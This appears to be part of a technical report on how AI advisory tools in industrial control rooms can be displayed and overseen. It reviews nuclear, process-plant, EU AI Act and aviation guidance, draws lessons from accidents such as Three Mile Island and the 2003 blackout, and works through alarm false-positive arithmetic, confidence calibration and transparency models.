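Section 14 of NUREG-0700 covers degraded instruments and displays. The underlying research is older than the date on *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* suggests, since a draft appeared in 2010. The guidance went into the 2020 edition of NUREG-0700. The researchers reviewed plants' operating experience and studies of failed sensors, controls and communication links. For example, they considered how a failed sensor could affect an operator's assessment of a low water level in the pressurizer.

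Under Section 9, the display should show the quality of the data that the automation uses (9.1-6). Operators should get an alert if automation fails to start when it should, for example if a backup feedwater pump has not started within a set time (9.2-3). They should have procedures for carrying on when the automation degrades or fails (9.8-1).

AI tools can meet all of these requirements, and doing so is much easier than explaining a model. The screen can mark doubtful readings, show when the model last ran, and change visibly when the model stops. Showing the time matters because a diagnosis from four minutes ago may look current. Some models replace a missing reading with an estimate to keep running, and the operator should know when that has happened. The software can also rerun the model with a doubtful reading changed to check whether the diagnosis stays the same.

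Errors are harder to detect when the model is working as designed. A broken sensor or lost data link often leaves signs that other equipment can detect, but a model that gives a wrong output for an unfamiliar event has not broken down, so no fault message appears.

### General display standards

Outside the nuclear industry, the general standard for control-room displays in process plants is ANSI/ISA-101.01 (2015). IEC 63303 (2024) is its international counterpart. Like the alarm standards, neither is binding by itself.

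Both deal mainly with how a company manages its displays over their lifetime. The company writes a display philosophy and a style guide, builds a set of standard elements, designs and tests its screens, controls later changes and trains its operators. Displays form a hierarchy, from an overview of the operator's whole area down to detailed and diagnostic screens.

The standards help a company decide where to put AI advice but not what the advice should contain. A refinery following them would check an AI tool against its style guide, so that red meant the same on the tool's screen as on every other screen. It could put the diagnosis on the display that operators use to handle upsets and the supporting evidence one level down. The refinery would have to decide for itself whether to show a confidence figure and how to warn operators that a situation is beyond what the model can handle.

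NUREG-0700 similarly recommends that displays for automation use the same abbreviations, symbols and conventions as the main displays (9.8-3 and 9.8-4). Vendors that sell one product with its own screen to many plants will find this difficult.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its rules on what users must be able to understand and do apply mainly to systems it classes as "high-risk". The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. In a control room, the deployer is the company that runs the plant.

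Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where relevant, any means of explaining its output. Much of this information can go in a manual, so the operator may never see it.

Article 14 requires the system to have an interface that allows people to oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act doesn't specify how a provider should achieve this, and a permanent warning at the edge of the screen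 would probably do little. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, so a plant could hardly use a high-risk tool and forbid its operators to reject the advice.

A neural network can meet these articles more easily than the 1994 guidelines, because the articles specify what people must be able to do and leave the method open. This also makes it harder to tell whether a provider has complied. Harmonised standards should eventually supply the detail, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

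Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. It also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but did not change the wording of the three articles. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. A tool already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally have to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

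Most high-risk control-room tools will fall under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude nuclear energy production and the oil sector. They also limit the category to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. A refinery tool could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product.

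Electricity grids are on the list, but the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown, but not if it warns the grid control centre of an impending outage so that an operator can switch loads to prevent it. It reasons that the warning system is one precaution among several, doesn't act by itself and only adds to the operator's options, and that "no outage is created" even if the warning is wrong.

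That reasoning does not account for how operators respond to warnings. An operator who switches loads because of a false warning changes the state of the grid, and one who has come to rely on the tool may miss an outage it fails to predict. The Act's safeguard against this is the passage on automation bias in Article 14, which would not apply because the tool is not high-risk.

The Commission's position has some merit, because if every advisory tool were high-risk, some companies would do without useful ones, and a grid's automatic protection works whether or not the advice is right. The draft therefore tells companies to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. But a backup such as an automatic trip often works by cutting off supply, which is the outcome the advice was meant to prevent.

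The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the amendment changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Components for "user assistance" are excluded only if they are unrelated to safety. A tool that shows operators how to stop a dangerous leak would seem to qualify because of its purpose alone. However, the amendment's introductory text excludes systems intended solely for user assistance without repeating the condition that they be unrelated to safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the exclusion as taking effect on 2 August 2028, eight months after the high-risk rules start to apply to the grids.

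The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). They are not binding, so they will not settle the matter. The general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Aviation

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly to air traffic control, which falls under separate EU aviation safety law. When the Commission makes rules under that law, it only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the technical work.

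In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA calls for users to have the information they need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, with a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context". It includes training, alerting, override and recovery in human oversight, and says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

An earlier EASA guidance document on machine learning separates the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that users need during operations. For users, the designer has to decide when an explanation should appear based on how urgent the situation is, and let users ask for more. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is. A controller with two converging aircraft might see only the recommended turn and the name of the other aircraft, and look up the rest afterwards. The NRC's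 "start brief" guideline leads to a similar display, but EASA's version makes the designer consider the time available.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which the trade site Unmanned Airspace reports cover both AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. The specifications do not yet bind air traffic centres. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as planning a second proposal to link this general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA lists the rules on air traffic management and controller licensing among those it may amend.

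### How the texts compare

| | NUREG-0700: guidance for US nuclear plants | EU AI Act: binding on high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | EASA: guidance and proposals for aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Status at a glance; reasons on request | Users can interpret the output correctly | Explanation suited to the task |
| Timing | No needless interruptions; no time limit for advice | No specific rule for advice | Explanation timed to suit the urgency |
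| Certainty | Certainty of each analysis, with the rationale | Accuracy in the instructions; no certainty figure for each output | Indication of how reliable the output is |
| Limits | Warning when a problem is beyond the tool; quality of input data | Limitations in the instructions; users can notice unexpected behaviour | Limitations and assumptions |
| Override | Users can redirect, stop or take over, with some exceptions | Users can disregard, override or stop | Override and recovery |

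Neither Section 9 of NUREG-0700 nor the AI Act gives a figure for how quickly advice must arrive or how often it may be wrong. A plant that buys an AI tool has to set those figures itself. It can use the allowable response time as a starting point for speed, but the alarm standards have no equivalent for accuracy because their targets are for the number of alarms, not the share that were correct.

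## What accident investigations found

Regulators and industry bodies wrote many of these rules because of accidents. In *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traces the interest in alarm design mainly to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The first edition of NUREG-0700 followed in 1981. Accident reports record what the screens showed and how operators interpreted it, sometimes minute by minute, but the accidents aren't independent proof of the rules they inspired.

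None of the accidents below involved AI. The displays still misled people in ways that an AI tool could repeat.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March with what Kemeny, who chaired the presidential inquiry, called "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction" (*An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, 1979). Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to bring it down, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

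The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room's indicator light for this valve showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed and did not heed other signs of a leak. The emergency procedure failed to state that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve.

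A second misreading did more damage. Emergency pumps started automatically and sent water into the reactor. The operators were used to keeping the pressurizer at a specified level and feared that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But the reactor was short of water, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. When a pressurizer leaks at the top, its level can rise while the rest of the system empties. The inquiry concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

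The panel showed the coolant's temperature and pressure but, according to the President's Commission, did not directly indicate that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. Water at 550°F stays liquid at 2,000 pounds per square inch but boils at 1,000, so neither gauge is enough by itself. An operator could use a table of boiling points to work out whether the water was boiling, but more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell well behind events and at one point jammed.

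A lit alarm gave operators little information, even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator light for one of the emergency feedwater valves.

The relief-valve light is the best evidence that a display should show what a sensor has measured, and that if it can only show a command, its label should say so. An accurate label would have been "Close signal sent." A diagnostic model that used the same signal as an input would also have started by wrongly treating the valve as closed. It might have corrected the error, since the pressure and other readings pointed to a leak, but probably only if its training had included a valve that stayed open after a signal to close.

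The missing steam indication supports a conclusion more favourable to advisory software. The operators had the readings but needed someone or something to combine them. A display of how close the coolant was to boiling would have done that without AI, using a short calculation that any operator could check.

A similar failure had occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was at 9% power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in a memo that the same mistake could be much worse at full power, but no new instructions reached operators in the 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident.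 Crews at two plants had misread the same pattern in the same way, which suggests that the fault lay largely in their displays and training.

### Milford Haven, 1994

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the control system indicated that a valve was open when it was shut. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists this among the causes of the accident on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had upset the plant that morning. Operators kept sending liquid into a vessel whose outlet was closed, and the liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke about five hours after the storm, and the escaping cloud exploded and injured 26 people.

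The usual figure for the alarm load is 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, with two operators to deal with them. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. It is also equivalent to 250 in ten minutes, 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Nobody can read alarms at that speed, let alone respond to them. The figure counts only the alarms the system presented, so it can't be used to work out how many the operators looked at or which ones might have helped.

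The alarm flood also draws attention to the last eleven minutes, although the trouble had begun hours earlier. HSE's criticism that the graphics gave no overview of the process may matter more. An operator who could see the vessel's inflow and outflow side by side would have had reason to doubt the "open" indication long before the flood.

An AI tool could have helped most with a single line stating that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving, provided that the line was based on flow measurements and not on the valve's reported position. Even that might not have been enough, because operators can understand a problem well and still hope to save production. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

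### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The local utility, FirstEnergy, had lost its alarms nearly two hours earlier. The timeline comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*. AEP is a neighbouring utility, and MISO was the regional body that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid.

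| Time | On the grid and in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon after | No sign of a failure |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP trips and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32; the operators have seen nothing |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Automatic pages go to IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
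| 15:05 | First major line lost | No alarm |
| 15:19 | AEP has confirmed the 14:27 trip on site | AEP phones again; an operator replies that without alarms they see no problem |
| 15:32 | Second major line lost | No alarm |
| 15:35–15:36 | Voltage disturbances at power plants; overloads | Several callers report trouble; operators suspect another system |
| 15:41–15:42 | Third major line lost | An operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
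| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips, and the blackout starts to spread | |

For 88 of those 112 minutes, the operators treated the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy and used it to dismiss people who told them otherwise. "I'm not showing anything," one of them said at about 15:35. Most of the control system was still collecting correct data. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have gone through the displays by hand, though slowly.

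One sign of the failure was that the screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, at times took up to 59 seconds. Another was that the paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew straight lines at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines. A frozen chart looks much like a chart of a steady grid, so a display that has stopped receiving data needs to change its appearance.

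IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The start-up checks showed every expected process running, but the alarm function was still frozen. The staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not check with the control room. Designers who plan to satisfy the rules on showing failed software with a light that means "running" could miss this kind of failure. The green circle on the Idaho prototype, for example, could have kept pulsing throughout. A better test would send an artificial event through the whole system at regular intervals and alert the operators if it produced no alarm.

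According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy also had no procedures to keep its operators aware of whether their main monitoring tools were working. The automatic pages went to the people who could repair the computers, but not to the operators who were relying on them.

MISO's problems were more like those of an AI advisory tool. Its software estimated the state of the whole grid from partial measurements, then predicted which further failures would cause overloads. At about 12:15 it produced a poor result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the software's automatic five-minute cycle to find the fault, fixed it, forgot to switch the cycle back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but a second line with the wrong status kept the software from reaching a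 solution for another hour.

A simpler MISO tool kept working, and no sensor had broken, but the tool gave wrong answers. After the first major line failed at 15:05, the tool's model still had that line in service, so it did not predict the overload that would follow if the second line failed. To spot the error, an operator would have needed to see which lines the tool assumed were in service and how recently anyone had confirmed their status. The NRC's guideline on showing the quality of input data would cover this if designers read "data" to include a model's assumptions.

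MISO received signals that circuit breakers on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened at 15:05. But its screens showed them as changes in breaker status, and operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO discovered that evening that the line had failed. Software that translated the signals into "Harding–Chamberlin line out of service" would have provided a modest but valuable diagnosis.

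Better information would have given the operators more time to act, though they might not have used it. The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand in the Cleveland–Akron area before 16:06 would have averted the wider blackout. An alarm at 15:05 would have given the operators an hour to decide on this, instead of the 24 minutes they had at 15:42. They did not try to disconnect customers. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its operators had never practised a major emergency on a simulator.

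The lines had failed because of overgrown trees. NERC coordinated reliability standards for the grid, and its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions by people and organisations. That account of responsibility is fair but less useful to a designer, who has to assume that software will sometimes stall and staff will sometimes forget to mention it.

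### Pryor Trust, 2018

The drillers at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma apparently switched off their alarms, whereas FirstEnergy lost its alarms unintentionally. Gas had entered the well while the crew was pulling out the drill pipe, and on 22 January 2018 the well blew out and caught fire. Five workers died in the driller's cabin, the rig's small control room.

A driller can detect gas entering a well when more drilling fluid comes out than expected. The night driller and the day driller both missed the signs. According to the CSB, recorded data indicate that the night driller turned off the entire alarm system, including its visual signals, at 6:30 the evening before the blowout. Apart from 20 seconds in the morning, it stayed off for the 14 hours until the blowout. The company that supplied the data warned that it had never compiled such a record and had not validated the method.

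Leaving the alarm system on might have made little difference. Most of the alarms that would have sounded had nothing to do with the gas, because the settings did not suit the work in progress. An alarm on the main fluid tanks, for example, is useful during drilling but a nuisance while the crew pulls out pipe using a separate tank. The drilling contractor's policy was for alarms to sound at a fluid gain or loss of 5 barrels, and never more than 10, but the recorded settings were a gain of 15 and a loss of 40. The contractor had not carried out an alarm rationalisation. The CSB doesn't know why the drillers turned the system off, but considers nuisance alarms a plausible reason.

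The CSB recommended alarms that change with the operation, and thought this could be as simple as disabling the tank alarms when the tanks were not in use. It also asked the two main suppliers of rig data systems to offer preset alarms for each operation. One supplier took a different approach, which the CSB's *Status Change Summary* records as an "acceptable alternative". The drilling contractors' association has since published guidelines on alarms for different operating modes, and the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) rates them as going beyond what the board asked for.

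An AI model could recognise the operation and change the alarm settings itself, if the screen showed which mode was active and let the driller correct it. The model might need correcting when equipment is set up unusually. At Pryor Trust, the crew had connected a hose differently from usual, which made the level in the small tank rise and fall and confused the people watching it. A model trained on the usual arrangement would probably have misinterpreted these changes too.

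The presidential commission on the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, quoted by the CSB, saw no apparent reason why rig displays could not include more sophisticated alarms and algorithms. But the CSB also cites a 2017 conference paper that reported between 6,000 and more than 50,000 alarms a week on modern offshore rigs. That is about 6 to 50 every ten minutes, compared with a target of about one for process plants. A new algorithm's warnings would compete with these alarms for operators' attention.

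### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS acted on the aircraft directly rather than advising the pilots, but the accidents are relevant to what people need to know about automation that works alongside them.

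Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that this information was missing because two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the software. Indonesian investigators, who examined the first crash, found that the lack of guidance made it harder for crews to respond. An alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors also did not work. The pilots received several speed and altitude warnings while the nose kept dropping, with no indication that these problems were connected.

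A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Without knowing that MCAS existed, they cut power to the motor it was using and landed safely. The hidden automation therefore left pilots to discover the remedy themselves, though it did not make a crash inevitable. Displays that follow the NRC's guidelines on monitoring automation would protect control-room operators from the same problem, and they should cover any software that filters alarms.

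### How far the reports can be trusted

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important clues look more obvious than they were. The calls to FirstEnergy were less clear than they look in a timeline, because some of the information was wrong. A tree-trimming crew, for example, reported a fault on one line when it had occurred on another. AEP's staff had working alarms and confirmation from the site, but at 15:20 they still decided to treat some of their evidence as a "fluke". Operators with better displays might also have hesitated.

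The records also leave unclear when and how FirstEnergy's operators learned that their alarms had failed. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms. If the operator wrote it at the time, someone knew about the failure from the start, but the Task Force couldn't tell whether it was added later. The Task Force's report also gives two conflicting accounts of what happened at 15:42. In one, an operator tells the IT staff about the alarm failure, and in the other, the IT staff call to tell the operators. Which account is right matters to anyone designing a warning of failed software.

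No investigation had a comparison group. The President's Commission judged that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room would have helped significantly at Three Mile Island. That is plausible but untested, and even with a better valve indicator the crew would still have had poor training and confusing procedures. The closest comparison is the incident at Davis-Besse, but it differed in reactor power as well as in how soon operators closed the block valve.

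FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed in other ways before 14 August without causing a blackout. It would help designers to know how operators noticed those failures, and how quickly, but accident reports tend to leave out failures that operators caught in time. None of the displays in these accidents gave a probability or an explanation for a diagnosis, so the reports contain no direct evidence of how operators would have used either.

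Investigators sometimes have useful records only by luck. At Three Mile Island, much of the useful data came from a recorder that the NRC had not required. The reactor's manufacturer had installed it temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed it.

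## What theory says an operator needs to be told

The accident reports do not establish how operators would use a stated probability of a fault, but probability theory can explain what that probability means. Theories of how operators reason and how people work with automation suggest what else the screen should show.

### How often a report is true

When an AI tool reports a fault, the operator wants to know how likely the fault is to be real. This probability, called the *positive predictive value*, differs from the detection rate, which is the share of real faults that the tool reports. A tool can detect nearly every fault and still be wrong in most of its reports.

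Bayes' rule connects the two figures. If p is the share of checks at which the fault is present, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy checks at which the tool reports a fault anyway), then:

positive predictive value = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The numerator counts true reports and the denominator counts all reports. Suppose the fault is present in 1 of 1,000 checks, and the tool reports it in 95% of the checks where it is present and 1% of the checks where it is not. In 100,000 checks, the fault is present 100 times, and the tool reports it 95 of those times. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false reports. So 95 of the 1,094 reports, or about 9%, are true.

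| False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Catching more faults would hardly raise the positive predictive value. If the tool caught all 100 faults at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the value would still be only 9%.

The example also overstates how common faults are. With one check a minute, a fault present in 1 in 1,000 checks is present for about 43 minutes a month. For a fault that occurs once in ten years and lasts an hour, only about 1% of reports would be true, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the sensors are very good.

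A vendor's figures from one site may not show how often alarms will be true at another. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used one simulated detector throughout their experiments, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The share of its alarms that were true rose from 10% when 5% of the products it inspected were faulty to 90% when 81% were faulty.

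By the same arithmetic, an alarm is more likely to be right when it is used for diagnosis than for early warning. In the Idaho scenario, the chance of a leak rises above 1 in 1,000 once the tank-level alarm has sounded. If the chance of a leak in the demineralizer loop is then 1 in 5, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate is right in 96% of its reports, up from 9%. However, the false-alarm rate may not stay at 1% during a disturbance.

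The tool's silence looks very reliable by comparison, largely because faults are rare. In the first example, the tool is silent at 98,901 healthy checks and 5 faulty ones, so its silence is right 99.995% of the time. The silence of a switched-off tool would still be right 99.9% of the time, which is roughly how FirstEnergy's failed alarm system could be mistaken for a working one.

### False reports from many detectors

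Operators also have to deal with the number of reports. Suppose a plant has 200 detectors, each checking once a minute with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

200 × 10 × 0.001 = 2 false reports every ten minutes

Two false reports every ten minutes is twice the target of about one alarm, even when nothing has gone wrong. Over a 12-hour shift, that makes 144 false reports, and if they occur independently, only about one ten-minute period in seven has none. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 20 every ten minutes, a permanent alarm flood. Keeping to no more than one false report a shift on average would require a rate of at most 1 in 144,000.

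A single detector that monitors the whole plant does better. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, calculates that one detector checking every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, which gives about three false alarms a day if the false-alarm rate per decision is 0.1% and 29 if it is 1%. But such a detector may show only that something is unusual, leaving the operator to find out what.

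These calculations assume that a detector performs on the plant as it did in testing. Blakely ran 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test loop filled with liquid sodium, adding the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both. For one type of disturbance, the better of two neural networks flagged 90% of the affected readings on the simulator but 1% on the real loop, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Differences between the two processes may explain part of the drop. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) gives another plausible reason: simulators leave out the noise and irregular faults of real chemical plants.

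False reports also cluster after disturbances. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026), four detectors each examined several hundred short, overlapping windows of data from each fault episode. After the fault had cleared, they gave a false signal in only 0.12 to 0.16% of windows, but 11 to 19% of episodes contained at least one, compared with about 0.1% or less before the fault. These detectors were for automatic protection, but an advisory tool that reads similar signals would probably also make most of its mistakes just after a disturbance, when operators are busiest.

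Designers can make the tool wait for two positive checks in a row before it reports a fault. If errors were independent, this would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01% and raise the positive predictive value in the first example from 9% to 90%. They usually aren't independent, because a drifting sensor that causes a false alarm now will still cause one a minute later. Waiting for the second check also leaves the operator a minute less to respond. Designers can also raise the threshold for a report. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a paper on a space rocket, raising one threshold from 0.75 to 0.92 cut false detections from 21 to 1. A stricter threshold usually makes the tool report real faults later or miss more of them.

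Ignoring a report that is probably false can do more harm than responding to it. If ignoring a real fault does harm M and responding to a false report does harm C, responding does less harm on average whenever the positive predictive value exceeds C ÷ (C + M). When a missed fault is 20 times as harmful as a needless response, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%, so even the report that is true 9% of the time deserves a response. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, where student pilots did better with four false alerts for every missed conflict than with a system that tended to miss conflicts.

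However, people don't always respond to alarms that are usually false. Manzey and colleagues had 256 people do tasks modelled on work in a chemical plant's control room, with equal penalties for missing a faulty product and for reworking a good one. Of the 35 participants who could not check the alarms and whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Ignoring them was mostly sensible given the equal penalties, but it would be a bad habit in a real plant.

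The habit largely disappeared when participants could look up the readings behind an alarm. Most then checked, even when only 10% of alarms were true, and doubling the time a check took to about 14 seconds made little difference. But with another task added, three of the 12 people in the 10% group went back to ignoring nearly every alarm. In these experiments, a check always showed whether the alarm was true, which a look at a plant's gauges may not. Even so, the results are a good argument for putting the evidence next to the report, where a busy operator can check it in seconds.

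### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A *likelihood alarm* has several levels, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one, so the operator can see which reports deserve attention first.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested three versions of an alarm on 44 students, who could not check whether an alarm was right. The versions differed only in their division into colours. The underlying detector was equally good in all three and gave 68 warnings in 100 trials.

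| Version | Signal | Times shown | Share that were true | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two warning levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three warning levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The extra levels reduced needless actions but not the number of missed faults. The bottom row suggests that this was because participants came to treat yellow much like green. About 6 of the 34 yellow warnings were true, and participants acted on only one of them.

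If people reduce three warning levels to two responses, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might work as well as a three-level alarm. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* (2019) and found that both alarms helped people distinguish true warnings from false ones. People missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, although its detector missed more on its own. Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from three levels over two.

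Likelihood alarms therefore seem useful for ranking reports, but they don't reduce their number. A plant that adds a "possible fault" level should expect operators to ignore it when they are busy and shouldn't rely on it to prevent anything serious.

### When a confidence figure is usable

A percentage is a likelihood alarm with many more levels, and it helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the diagnoses a tool displays at 90% turn out to be right. If only 60% are right, an operator who believes the figure will check too little. If 99% are right, the operator will waste time on checks. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice to industry, links the first error to automation bias and the second to operators ignoring good advice.

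Calibration is separate from accuracy. In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025), a diagnostic system's designers adjusted its confidence figures, which cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from about 19 percentage points to 4. The system was right 95.7% of the time both before and after the change.

Without such an adjustment, the figures can be nearly meaningless. In *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), a model that diagnosed network faults stated a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 74 of 104 cases, and its accuracy did not rise steadily with its stated confidence. A score based on whether repeated runs agreed and whether the cited evidence was valid tracked accuracy better.

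A figure can also be calibrated in the laboratory and badly wrong on the plant. Suppose engineers test a network on equal numbers of faulty and healthy examples, and its 90% is right 90% of the time. The readings that produce a 90% are then nine times as common with the fault as without it. On a plant where the fault is present in 1 of 1,000 checks, there are 999 healthy checks for every faulty one, so the real probability is:

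9 ÷ (9 + 999) = 0.9%

By the same calculation, a displayed 99.9%, the figure on the Idaho screen, would be right half the time. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common the fault is, but they often have only a rough estimate for serious faults.

Besides being calibrated, the figures an operator sees need to be high when the fault is present and low when it isn't. A tool that displayed "0.1% chance of a leak" at every check would be perfectly calibrated in the first example but no help to the operator. A figure for the diagnosis also doesn't cover the recommended action, because, as *ADMITBench* points out, a system can get the diagnosis right and the action wrong.

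### The decision ladder

Designers also have to choose what to display besides the probability, and they can start from how operators reason. Jens Rasmussen described the steps from a signal to an action as a "decision ladder", which Cho and Lee use as the basis for their nuclear display. The operator notices an alert, observes the readings, identifies the state of the plant, predicts the consequences, weighs the options, and then chooses a procedure and carries it out. The ladder separates this mental work from the knowledge it produces, and a designer can ask what information each step requires.

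In the Idaho leak, the alert is the falling tank level. Observing means comparing the water entering the demineralizer loop with the water leaving it, and identifying means concluding that the loop is leaking. The operator then estimates how long the tank's water will last and decides whether to isolate the loop or trip the reactor. A display that showed only "open AOP-016" would omit the reasoning behind that instruction, so the operator could not judge whether it was sound.

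Experienced operators often skip steps on the ladder, and Rasmussen allowed for these shortcuts. Bye observes that operators often get an overview of the plant by recognizing patterns in the alarms. A display that leads them through every step could slow them down when the fault is familiar. But shortcuts are dangerous when a familiar pattern has an unfamiliar cause, as at Three Mile Island, where operators took a rising pressurizer level to mean too much water. The display should therefore show the intermediate steps without making operators click through them.

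A more serious limitation is that the ladder covers what operators need to know about the plant but has no step for what they need to know about the tool. When software identifies faults for them, operators also need to know how often it is right and which faults it can't recognise. The ladder also depends on the designer's foresight. A team that analyses how operators choose among existing procedures will produce a display suited to events that have a procedure.

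### The three-level transparency model

Chen and colleagues started from the tool. Their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, developed for military staff who work with robots and software agents, divides what a tool should disclose into three levels:

- **Level 1:** what the tool is trying to do and what it is doing now.
- **Level 2:** why, including the facts and constraints it has taken into account.
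- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

For the leak, level 1 might be "recommends diverting flow around the demineralizer". Level 2 would add that more water is entering the loop than leaving it. Level 3 would add that the tank level should then stop falling, and how probable that is. This information fills the gap in the decision ladder, and NUREG-0700's guidelines on monitoring automation recommend providing much of it.

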